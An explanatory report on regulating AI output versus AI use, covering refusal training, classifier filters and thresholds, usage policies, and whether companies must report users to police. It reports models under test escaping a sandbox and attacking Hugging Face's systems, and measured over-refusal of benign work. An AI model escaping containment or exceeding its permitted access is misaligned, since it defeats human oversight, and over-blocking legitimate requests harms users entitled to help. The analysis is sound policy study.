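# Regulating what AI produces versus what people do with it

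## What is the difference between regulating what AI produces and regulating what people do with it?

The artificial intelligence (AI) models that most people now use are programs that learned from very large amounts of text, images or computer code, and that produce new text, images or code on request. Some of this output can help a person do harm. Governments and the companies that build the models can limit what a model will produce, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests. Or they can let the model answer and limit what people do with the answer, which is how the law treats kitchen knives and photocopiers.

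Most AI policy mixes the two approaches, and public discussion seldom separates them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills that American state lawmakers introduced in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The bills covered subjects as different as faked images, biased decision software and AI systems that escape human control, but the press called them all "AI legislation".

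### From request to harm

Someone might give a model the code of a web server and ask it to find mistakes that would let an outsider take the server over. Programmers often ask this about their own code so they can repair it, and a person who plans to break into somebody else's server would use the same words. Finding such mistakes is a dual-use skill, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses, as many chemicals, machine tools and programs do. The path from the model to any damage has six steps: access, prompt, generated text, possession, act and damage.

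A person first needs access to a model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can ask who its customers are and offer vetted access, which means giving a less restricted model only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, and chose which businesses could use it early to prepare their defences. Governments can also restrict access. After Anthropic released another model, Fable, the US government blocked non-Americans from using it, according to Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Neither companies nor governments can restrict access in these ways to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers.

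The text a user sends is the prompt. The company can stop the exchange in two ways. The model may decline to help, a trained behaviour called refusal. Or an output filter, a separate automated check, may block a prompt or response that it scores as harmful. The filter is usually a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), and it can block a prompt before the model has written anything. Both measures make mistakes. One such mistake is over-blocking, which means stopping a legitimate request, such as the one from the programmer who only wanted to fix a server.

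If the model answers, the person has a list of flaws, perhaps with working code that exploits one of them, but nobody has been harmed yet. The company can still check its records, close the account or alert the police. Courts can usually do little at this stage, though there are exceptions. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for example, makes it an offence to obtain a program or data in order to use it for a break-in.

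The programmer then uses the list to repair the server, while the intruder uses it to break into someone else's machine. Two sets of rules apply to the break-in. One is the developer's usage policy (some companies call it an "acceptable-use policy"), in which the developer says what its model may not be used for. A customer who breaks it can lose the account. The other is criminal law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access a federal crime whatever tool the intruder used.

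Damage is the last step, and courts can respond by imposing prison terms or ordering compensation. The amount of damage depends partly on the victim, since an attack on a flaw that the owner has already repaired does nothing. Where this kind of defensive work is possible, Curl and Rozenshtein recommend it over trying to keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers.

AI agents, models that can operate other software and carry out a task over many steps, shorten this sequence. An agent told to find and test flaws may write the attack and run it within the same minute, without any person ever having the list. Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* argues that as agents become more autonomous, it gets harder to attribute their actions to a user or a developer. This is a problem for any scheme that depends on finding the human who acted, but less so for a company that can block the agent's next command.

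### Two points of control, two kinds of rule-maker

Generation-side control is any rule or technical measure that limits what a model will produce, including refusals, output filters, and laws that require companies to have them. Use-side control is any rule, whether in a contract or a law, that limits what people may do with a model or its output. It applies when someone misuses the model or output or causes damage with it, and sometimes when they merely possess it.

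Access rules and monitoring fall between the two. An access rule determines who can use the model, but by itself it doesn't change the model's answers or the user's duties afterwards. Companies monitor what the model generates to find out what users are doing, and they usually enforce the usage policy by closing accounts. They also combine access rules with limits on output. For example, a vetted security firm may get a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, so the identity check determines which output limits apply.

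The point of control does not settle who makes the rule. A company or a state can make rules at either point:

| | A company makes the rule | A state makes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Generation** | A developer trains its model to refuse requests for working attack code | California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to keep a protocol against producing suicide and self-harm content |
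| **Use** | A usage policy forbids customers to break into other people's computers | Computer-crime statutes cover break-ins, with or without AI |

Much of what belongs in the bottom right cell is older than AI. Sector law governs an activity, such as medicine, lending or hiring, whatever tool is used. A bank that turns down a loan applicant has to comply with lending law whether a clerk or a model scored the application. British policy relies heavily on sector law. Ritchie quotes a minister, Baroness Lloyd, who describes AI as regulated "at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors". The Trump administration's policy framework of March 2026 takes a similar approach. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, an approving commentary from the advocacy group Taxpayers Protection Alliance, quotes its advice to create no new federal rulemaking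 body for AI and to leave applications to existing regulators.

European Union law distinguishes the provider, which puts an AI system on the market, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. A software firm that sells a program for sorting job applications is a provider, and the employer who runs it on applicants is a deployer. These roles correspond only loosely to generation and use. Many of a provider's duties concern documentation and testing, which don't limit output. A person who uses a chatbot for personal reasons is not legally a deployer, though that person may well be the one who causes harm. American drafts draw a comparable line. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a federal draft from June that covered the developers of frontier models, the most capable models of the day, and left most deployers outside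 its direct scope.

### "Regulate use, not models"

The best-known slogan in this area, "regulate AI use, not AI development," contrasts use with how companies build models, rather than with what the models produce. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, has done the most to spread it. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) sets out the firm's case. Perault argues that lawmakers held people liable for what they did online without regulating the internet's underlying protocols. Similarly, someone who injures another person with a hammer faces prosecution, but no separate legal regime dictates how to make hammers. Fraud, discrimination and deceptive trade practices are already illegal with or without AI, so he thinks governments should focus on enforcement, including technical training for prosecutors. He also argues that rules on how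 companies build models would cost startups more than they would cost large firms, which can afford the lawyers.

Perault objects to compliance duties that apply to a model because of the mathematics used to build it. The leading example was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, after an amendment, at a cost of at least $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and to take reasonable care to avoid them. None of these requirements prohibited a model from producing particular text or code.

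Rules of this sort are development rules, which govern how a company tests a model, what it discloses, and how well it guards the model against theft. They need not limit any output. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under California's law, SB 53, the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report a safety incident or breaks its own published framework, with damages of up to $1 million. A developer could fully comply with such a law while its model answered every request to find flaws in a program. However, a law that required content filters would be generation-side control, and Curl and Rozenshtein list such filters, along with cybersecurity safeguards and "kill switches", among the design features that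 a law could demand of developers.

Some of the harms that development rules address involve no user. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) describe an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing unreleased models on a set of cybersecurity challenges. The models searched for the answers online, escaped their sandbox (a sealed computing environment), and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No customer was involved, so there was no usage policy or criminal intent to consider, and the usual output filters, which screen customers' requests, would not have applied either. MacCarthy and Beier conclude that the law has to cover the testing itself, and it is hard to see how a rule about use would help with this kind of incident.

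Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) proposes regulating more than harmful uses of AI. "Punish harmful uses of AI" is the first of nine pillars in a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, but the fourth is a national standard for model transparency, with disclosures about who built a model and what period its data covers. The section on children would also require providers to have protocols for refusing to help users harm themselves, which would be a legal control on what AI produces. In the a16z podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, the firm's representatives argue for focusing on harmful uses until people better understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those that already exist. New evidence could therefore change their position.

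*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, rejects the choice between the two approaches and argues that both use flawed triggers for regulation. It objects to thresholds like SB 1047's because training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, has become a poor guide to what the model can do. In the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, whose gains came largely from new training methods and from the time it spent working on each answer. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

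Rules on use are no better. Texas legislators considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was broad enough to cover a small employer who posts a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. They add that users can rarely detect a dangerous trait that a model acquired in training, such as a tendency to deceive users.

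Their alternative is to regulate companies. A statute might cover any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, much as banking supervision varies with the size of the bank. They concede that this would miss dangerous models from smaller firms if such capabilities spread widely. They also leave open what the rules would require, which could range from disclosure to the kind of supervision that nuclear plants face. The proposal therefore determines only whom the law covers, and a person could accept it while holding any view about what models should refuse to write. Leicht also favours regulating companies and other inputs such as computing power, but he would relax control over particular outputs and accept that some scams will happen and some crimes will get easier. He argues that the ability that makes a model a good tutor also makes it useful to criminals,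 and that rules written for one harm at a time cannot weigh the benefit against the harm.

Others want binding rules on the most powerful models. Ritchie, writing for a prospective British government under Andy Burnham, notes that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised such rules for the handful of companies building these models. He wants them in addition to sector law, just as road safety has rules for drivers and also requires seatbelts in every car. If models ought to resist jailbreaks (tricks that get round refusals), a government can require this of the few companies able to do it, rather than of thousands of businesses that cannot. At a minimum, he wants the government to enforce what most frontier companies have already promised voluntarily, including tests before release.

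In the United States this camp has gained ground fast. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act asked for model documentation, independent audits and incident reports, scaled to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By early December it was one of three serious bills in Congress, along with the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any release of an advanced model, which in their view would put the Trump administration's current practice into law. California may move sooner. A report commissioned by its governor calls for authority to issue emergency shutdown orders (Hashim, Irwin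 and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*), and the governor-elect has promised to start on its recommendations in January.

When a regulator blocks a model's release, neither programmers nor intruders can get access to it. If the regulator approves the release, someone still has to decide whether the model should answer when a stranger pastes in a web server's code.

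## How do refusals and output filters work, and what do they block by mistake?

A developer can influence a model's reply to a stranger at five stages: when it selects the training data, when it trains the model to refuse, when classifiers screen the exchange, when the system chooses which model answers, and when staff review the logs afterwards. No safeguard is fully robust, so developers combine several. Anthropic's 2026 publications on Claude Fable 5 describe most of these stages in unusual detail. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards that allow the company to sell it to everyone.

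### Training data and refusals

Developers can remove harmful material from a model's data before training. *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview Clifford wrote for the research organisation GovAI when GPT-4 was a leading model, gives the example of OpenAI, which removed sexual and violent content from the training data for its image generator DALL-E 3. This approach works best for material with few good uses. Programmers need to know how attackers break into web servers in order to keep them out, so a model that had never read about such attacks would also be worse at defence.

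After the main training run, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Some examples pair an irresponsible request with the reply the developer wants. In other cases, human raters or another AI model score several possible replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Clifford, OpenAI reduced rule-breaking responses by 82% in GPT-4, but this sort of fine-tuning also makes models refuse some harmless requests.

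Refusal training teaches a model to decline when the user seems to mean harm and otherwise to help in full. This works badly for dual-use questions, because the model has to treat a programmer and an intruder who ask the same question alike.

In August 2025 OpenAI changed the target of this training for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the new method, called safe completion, which scores the model's answer instead of rewarding the model for sorting prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An answer that breaks OpenAI's safety policy loses reward, and a serious breach loses more than a minor one. An answer within the policy earns reward for being useful, even if it offers only general information or a safer alternative to the instructions the user wanted. Given the web server's code, a model trained this way could point out the flaw and explain how to fix it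 without writing a program that exploits it. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and reported that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful on dual-use prompts and that its remaining mistakes were less serious.

The hard part is then deciding how much detail is too much. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 sometimes answered opening questions in more technical depth than they called for, before the user's purpose was clear. In one test conversation about weapons, it went into forensic serial-number stamping. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the material was easy to find elsewhere and the model still withheld operational specifics. Before launch, Anthropic wrote a limit for illegal drugs into Fable 5's system prompt, the standing text that precedes each conversation. The instruction is to decline specifics such as doses and drug combinations but still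 give information that could save a life in the moment.

### Classifiers, rerouting and logs

A developer can retrain an output filter in weeks without changing the model. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter has two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic. The probe is a small calculation on the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. When the probe flags an exchange, a language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier examines it, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block it.

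The probe has to use little computing power because it runs on everything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calculates the computation for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 internal values in each. A probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per value, or 2 × 46 × 4,096, which is about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or piece of a word). The paper treats this amount as negligible, and in its tests on weapons-related prompts, such probes performed about as well as fine-tuned classifiers that need far more computing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, describes a similar cascade that sets two thresholds on the probe's score and sends only the uncertain cases between them to a language model, which needs more computing than the probe. A wider gap between the thresholds means more computing and fewer decisions based on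 the probe alone.

To train the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, added variations that imitate evasion attempts, and gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents. It then ran the filter on ExploitBench, a test in which models build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The test included no attempts to evade the filter and no legitimate work, so it measures only how often the filter misses undisguised misuse.

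When one of Fable 5's filters fires in Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to the company's most recent Opus model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own programs to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason by default, but can opt in to automatic rerouting. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal, which is surely true for someone with a harmless question. Rerouting is only safe if the substitute model can't complete the high-risk requests, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to do so.

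Anthropic originally hid one safeguard from users. When they asked for help developing frontier language models, it made the answers less effective through methods such as modifying the prompt, without notifying them or switching to another model. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Two days after launch, Anthropic's revised system card described a visible switch to an Opus model instead. The visible switch is more candid and could also improve accuracy, because people can't report a filter's mistakes if they don't know it has fired.

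Developers can't use logs to take back an answer, but they can use them to detect misuse that no single request shows. Clifford describes how a developer might warn, temporarily restrict or ban a user whose requests a filter repeatedly blocks. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It wanted the data to detect new attacks, including attacks spread over many requests, and to find false positives. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every instance of human access, and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. Business customers with strict confidentiality rules still had reason to object, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* concedes that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

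The company changed course with Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Under the new scheme, businesses keep the data in cloud storage they control, and by default their own staff do any human review. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the scheme will arrive in phases from the autumn and that eligible customers can use the model with no data retention until then.

A developer keeps all these layers only while it runs the model itself. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty controls that operate when people use a model. It finds that further fine-tuning removes the controls built into the model, while those run by a platform can persist. An open-weight model therefore comes without the developer's filters, rerouting and logs.

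### The threshold and the safety margin

Classifiers typically return a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks. A lower threshold lets less misuse through but blocks more legitimate requests. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake, but once it is built, the developer has to trade one against the other.

The right threshold for blocking a request depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, H the harm from answering a malicious request, and C the harm from blocking a legitimate one. Blocking is worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + H). If answering a malicious request does a thousand times as much harm as a wrong block, the developer should block anything with more than about a one in 1,000 chance of being malicious. If it does a million times as much, the threshold falls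 to about one in a million. A developer that takes biological weapons seriously will therefore block many requests that it believes are innocent. Rerouting a request instead of refusing it lowers C, because the user still gets a decent answer, and so justifies a lower threshold.

Nobody knows H or p with much precision. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, propose a way to estimate part of the calculation. Testers attack the safeguards, and the developer measures how much effort it takes to get past them. The developer then uses a quantitative model to estimate how far that added effort would deter misuse, and updates the risk estimate after release. The weak point is the model of the attackers, because there is little data on how people who plan rare, catastrophic crimes respond to obstacles.

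In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that its cybersecurity classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. This margin reduces the number of harmful requests that get through. It also limits the damage when someone gets slightly past the classifier, because what they reach is usually still harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users, so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

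Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it could not yet precisely separate dangerous research from ordinary research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples of the difficulty. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, first isolated toxic components of snake venom. The company says the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months.

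In June 2026 Anthropic accepted more false positives in its cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon researchers had reported a gap in them, and the US government responded with an export order that led Anthropic to take the model offline for nearly three weeks. Before restoring access, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the new classifier adds little protection against attackers despite the extra false positives, although it helped to settle the dispute.

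### Why a small error rate blocks many people

In an example with invented numbers, a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the legitimate ones. Each day it blocks 99 malicious requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones. Only about one block in 500 is correct, even though the filter makes the right decision on 99.5% of all requests.

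The reason is the base rate, meaning the share of requests that are malicious to begin with. When that share is tiny, even a small percentage of the legitimate requests far outnumbers the malicious ones. The table shows what happens to the same invented traffic if the developer builds a more precise filter or raises the threshold:

| Filter | Malicious requests stopped, of 100 | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
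|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.5% | 99 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| More precise: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Higher threshold: catches 90%, wrongly blocks 0.05% | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |

The filter in the bottom row wrongly blocks about 5,000 fewer legitimate users a day than the one in the middle row, but it lets nine more malicious requests through. That would clearly be worthwhile for requests about picking locks, but probably not for requests about growing a dangerous virus.

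A block is also weak evidence against the person who sent the request. In the example, a company that closed an account after one block would punish about 500 innocent people for every guilty one, so it makes sense to check the logs for repeated attempts before acting. Blocks are much more reliable where misuse is common. If one request in ten were malicious, about 96% of the original filter's blocks would be correct.

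### Measurements of over-blocking

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This figure doesn't measure how often they block by mistake, because it counts correct and mistaken interventions together. It also counts sessions, which may contain many requests, and averages over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or software flaws. Security workers had a different experience. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training body, told the trade publication CSO that the system had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, acknowledged at launch that the filters might block some benign requests.

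Anthropic also tests for over-blocking directly. It gives each model prompts that are sensitive in subject but appropriate to answer, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counts how many the model declines. Fable 5 declined 0.01% of them without a system prompt and 0.49% on the claude.ai website, with the system prompt in place. On a matching set of harmful prompts, Anthropic judged 96.94% of responses harmless without the system prompt and 98.51% on claude.ai. The claude.ai setting therefore had fewer harmful responses but more mistaken refusals, which is the trade-off described in the previous section.

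These rates look very low for a model that launched with almost all biology queries blocked. One likely explanation is that the test covers the usage policy broadly, so biology is a small part of it. Another is that a prompt rerouted to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer, so it may not count as a refusal, although a biologist who paid for Fable 5 would have considered it one.

A filter's measured rate of false positives can vary more than tenfold with the choice of test questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's filter wrongly flagged 1.50% of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder set written by experts. The researchers concluded that judging complex technical content can take more expertise than the classifier has. Larger classifiers with the same resistance to attack generally produced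 fewer false positives on the chemistry questions. This suggests that some over-blocking comes from weak classifiers and will shrink as they improve, though improvement won't help when a legitimate and a malicious request are identical.

The 2026 follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, instead adjusts every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so that the rates at which attacks succeed are easy to compare. But that 0.1% mostly reflects ordinary requests for things like recipes and cover letters, so a filter could meet the target while still refusing legitimate questions from a large share of chemists. Google's team deals with this by including a separate category of "hard negatives", which are harmless examples chosen because they are easy to confuse with harmful ones.

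Refusals by the models themselves vary just as widely. For *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for checking genetic designs, researchers gave three Claude models a mixture of toxin sequences and benign ones to screen:

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Benign sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 refused more than a third of the harmless sequences, and Opus 4.8 refused about one in fifteen. The difference between the two models on toxins is small enough to be due to chance. Haiku 4.5 allowed every toxin and all but one of the harmless sequences. Its stated reason for not allowing that one was that the sequence contained invalid codes.

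The researchers also point out that a refusal to engage with a sequence doesn't show that the model recognised it as dangerous. Their measured detection rate changed by roughly a factor of ten depending on whether they counted refusals as detections or left them out. Published figures for safety filters are hard to compare unless each source reports how it counted refusals.

Anthropic has since narrowed Fable's filters. In August 2026 it reported that a new biology classifier rerouted about 85% fewer biology-related requests across its products. Staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to add detailed exceptions for benign uses. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Users can now ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions.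 Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, so Fable remains unusable for professional drug development.

Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of this drop came from more precise classifiers and part from a change of policy. Anthropic now lets the model look for vulnerabilities, and in September it permitted requests that it had counted as ambiguous in June. A fall in blocks therefore doesn't by itself show that a filter has become more accurate, since the developer may only have decided to allow more. Anthropic still kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, whose filters trigger more often than those on the less capable Opus 5. Its November successor, Fable 5.2, also has strong safeguards in both fields, and in *Introducing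 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) Anthropic invites organisations that need fewer restrictions to apply for access to Mythos.

If the programmer with the web server had asked Fable 5 to find flaws when it launched in June, the request would have gone to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Fable 5.1 answers that request itself, but a request for code that exploits the flaw still goes to an Opus model, even if the programmer only wants to check that the repair worked.

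## How do usage policies and ordinary law govern what people do with AI?

Anthropic's terms allow the programmer to ask for that exploit. The company forbids customers to find or exploit flaws in a system without its owner's authorisation, but permits testing on systems they own. Its filters can't tell who owns the server, so they stop a request that the contract allows. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* acknowledges that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A contract can make a rule depend on ownership, purpose or consent, but the company then has to find out whether customers follow it.

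### What the policies contain

Klyman (2024) explains in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that developers bind customers to a usage policy by writing it into their terms of service or a model's copyright licence. Klyman compared 30 developers' policies and counted 127 distinct restrictions, though which ones each company adopted varied widely. A customer whose plans breach one developer's policy may therefore find another developer that allows them.

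Anthropic's usage policy has fifteen categories of prohibitions that apply to every user. Many cover acts that are already crimes, such as human trafficking and forging documents. Others go further than the law in most countries, such as the bans on using Claude for erotic chat or to suggest whom the police should arrest. The ban on sexually explicit content restricts what the model writes, although it appears in a policy about use. Klyman notes that developers often filter training data and train models to refuse requests with their usage policies in mind, so the same document can be both a contract with customers and a specification for safeguards.

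Anthropic allows uses that can seriously affect someone's life, but attaches conditions. It lists eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment. A landlord who uses Claude to rank rental applications must have a qualified person review the ranking, with authority to change it, and must tell applicants that AI was involved. Some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim in full, need no human review, but paying only part of the claim does. Customers who let the model control dangerous machinery must have someone who can stop it at any time, and safety limits that work independently of the model.

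These conditions look a lot like sector law, but only Anthropic can enforce them. A rejected tenant is not a party to the contract and would usually have no way to know that the review never happened.

Companies often revise their usage policies. Until September 2025, Anthropic banned all campaign and lobbying material. It then narrowed the ban to deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters, and added detail on hacking and agents. The same revision limited its conditions on high-risk uses to consumer-facing products. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude to advise or decide about an individual in the listed areas. Its rules on machinery are also new. In October 2025, OpenAI merged its rules into a single policy, which bars tailored legal or medical advice without the involvement of a licensed professional, and automated high-stakes decisions in areas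 such as housing and credit without human review.

Some customers get different terms. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for government bodies to fit their public mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. However, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits in 2026. Security and biology professionals can apply for access with adjusted filters.

Consumers have to accept the standard terms of AI services. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat from the position of a consumer in the European Union. They collected 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025, and two people independently answered 59 questions about each service. All six companies restricted what users could enter or generate, disclaimed any guarantee of accuracy, and reserved the right to change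 the service without notice. None clearly described the features users were getting.

The companies also make users solely responsible for whether outputs meet the provider's rules. Pandit and colleagues object that users can't guarantee this, because they neither control the model nor know how it works. That objection seems right for accidental breaches but weak for someone who spent an hour trying to get a prohibited answer. The terms are also hard to read. The study's two annotators recorded different information 86 times across the six services, sometimes because one had missed a clause, and a colleague with experience of legal texts had to settle each case. The study covers the rights companies reserve, but not how often they use them.

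### From a flagged conversation to a closed account

Anthropic lists the penalties for a suspected breach as a warning, slower or more limited service, suspension, and termination. A company first has to detect the breach, usually through automated monitoring, and staff often check what the system flagged.

The best-documented example comes from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 27 others on 10 February 2026 (Government of British Columbia, 2026). Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

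O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described in a letter to Canada's AI minister how the company handled an account. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to alert the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the policy but did not report it to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

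The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT, and banning an account is a weak penalty if the person can open another one. OpenAI has a system for recognising people who come back after a ban for violence, but it discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave that account to the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, also describes continued use through other accounts.

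Bans may achieve more against organised groups, because investigators can follow one account to others. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led the company to a supposedly Israeli institute. The institute's website carried copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that the campaign had reached fairly small audiences. It had no power over the website, so it could only publicise what it had found.

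Companies publish little about enforcement. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI alerted the police about users more than 200 times in that quarter. That is a little over two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users. The company published no other figure, and it's impossible to judge whether this is too many or too few without knowing how many conversations staff reviewed and what the police found. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to police within six weeks, one of them after a user allegedly threatened its chief executive. Brinsa (2026) complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company has published no threshold for either report.

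### Must a company report its users?

American law requires online providers that learn of child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearinghouse, though it doesn't require them to search for it. OpenAI made about 75,000 of these reports in the first half of 2025. Anthropic promises in its usage policy to report this material and cases where a child may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse. The policy contains no similar promise about threats of violence.

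An abusive image is illegal in itself, so staff can recognise the offence by looking at it. A conversation about shooting people is harder to judge because it may be fiction, despair, research or a plan, and in most cases it isn't a crime. American law generally allows, but doesn't require, a provider to disclose a user's messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens life, although it is unclear how far this covers chatbots.

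OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referring users to police before it wrote to the Canadian minister. It no longer expected a user to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that under the newer protocol it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. These commitments are voluntary, so OpenAI could weaken them later.

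The victims' families want courts to recognise a legal duty to report. A suit filed in April 2026 accuses OpenAI of negligence for failing to report the attacker (Michigan Public, 2026, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*). The province of British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September, and *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts theirs as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case before the same California court. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders declined. It claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). It wants OpenAI to pay for the emergency response, health care, and the demolition and replacement of the school. No court has tested these allegations,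 and OpenAI says British Columbia is the proper place to argue the merits.

The central claim rests on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case in which a patient told his psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Sharma notes that no court has ever applied this duty to an AI company. A therapist examines the patient in person within a professional relationship, while OpenAI's staff had only text. The victim in *Tarasoff* was also identifiable, while O'Leary's account mentions no named target. But if the province can prove that trained reviewers concluded there was a real danger, the company's position begins to resemble the therapist's.

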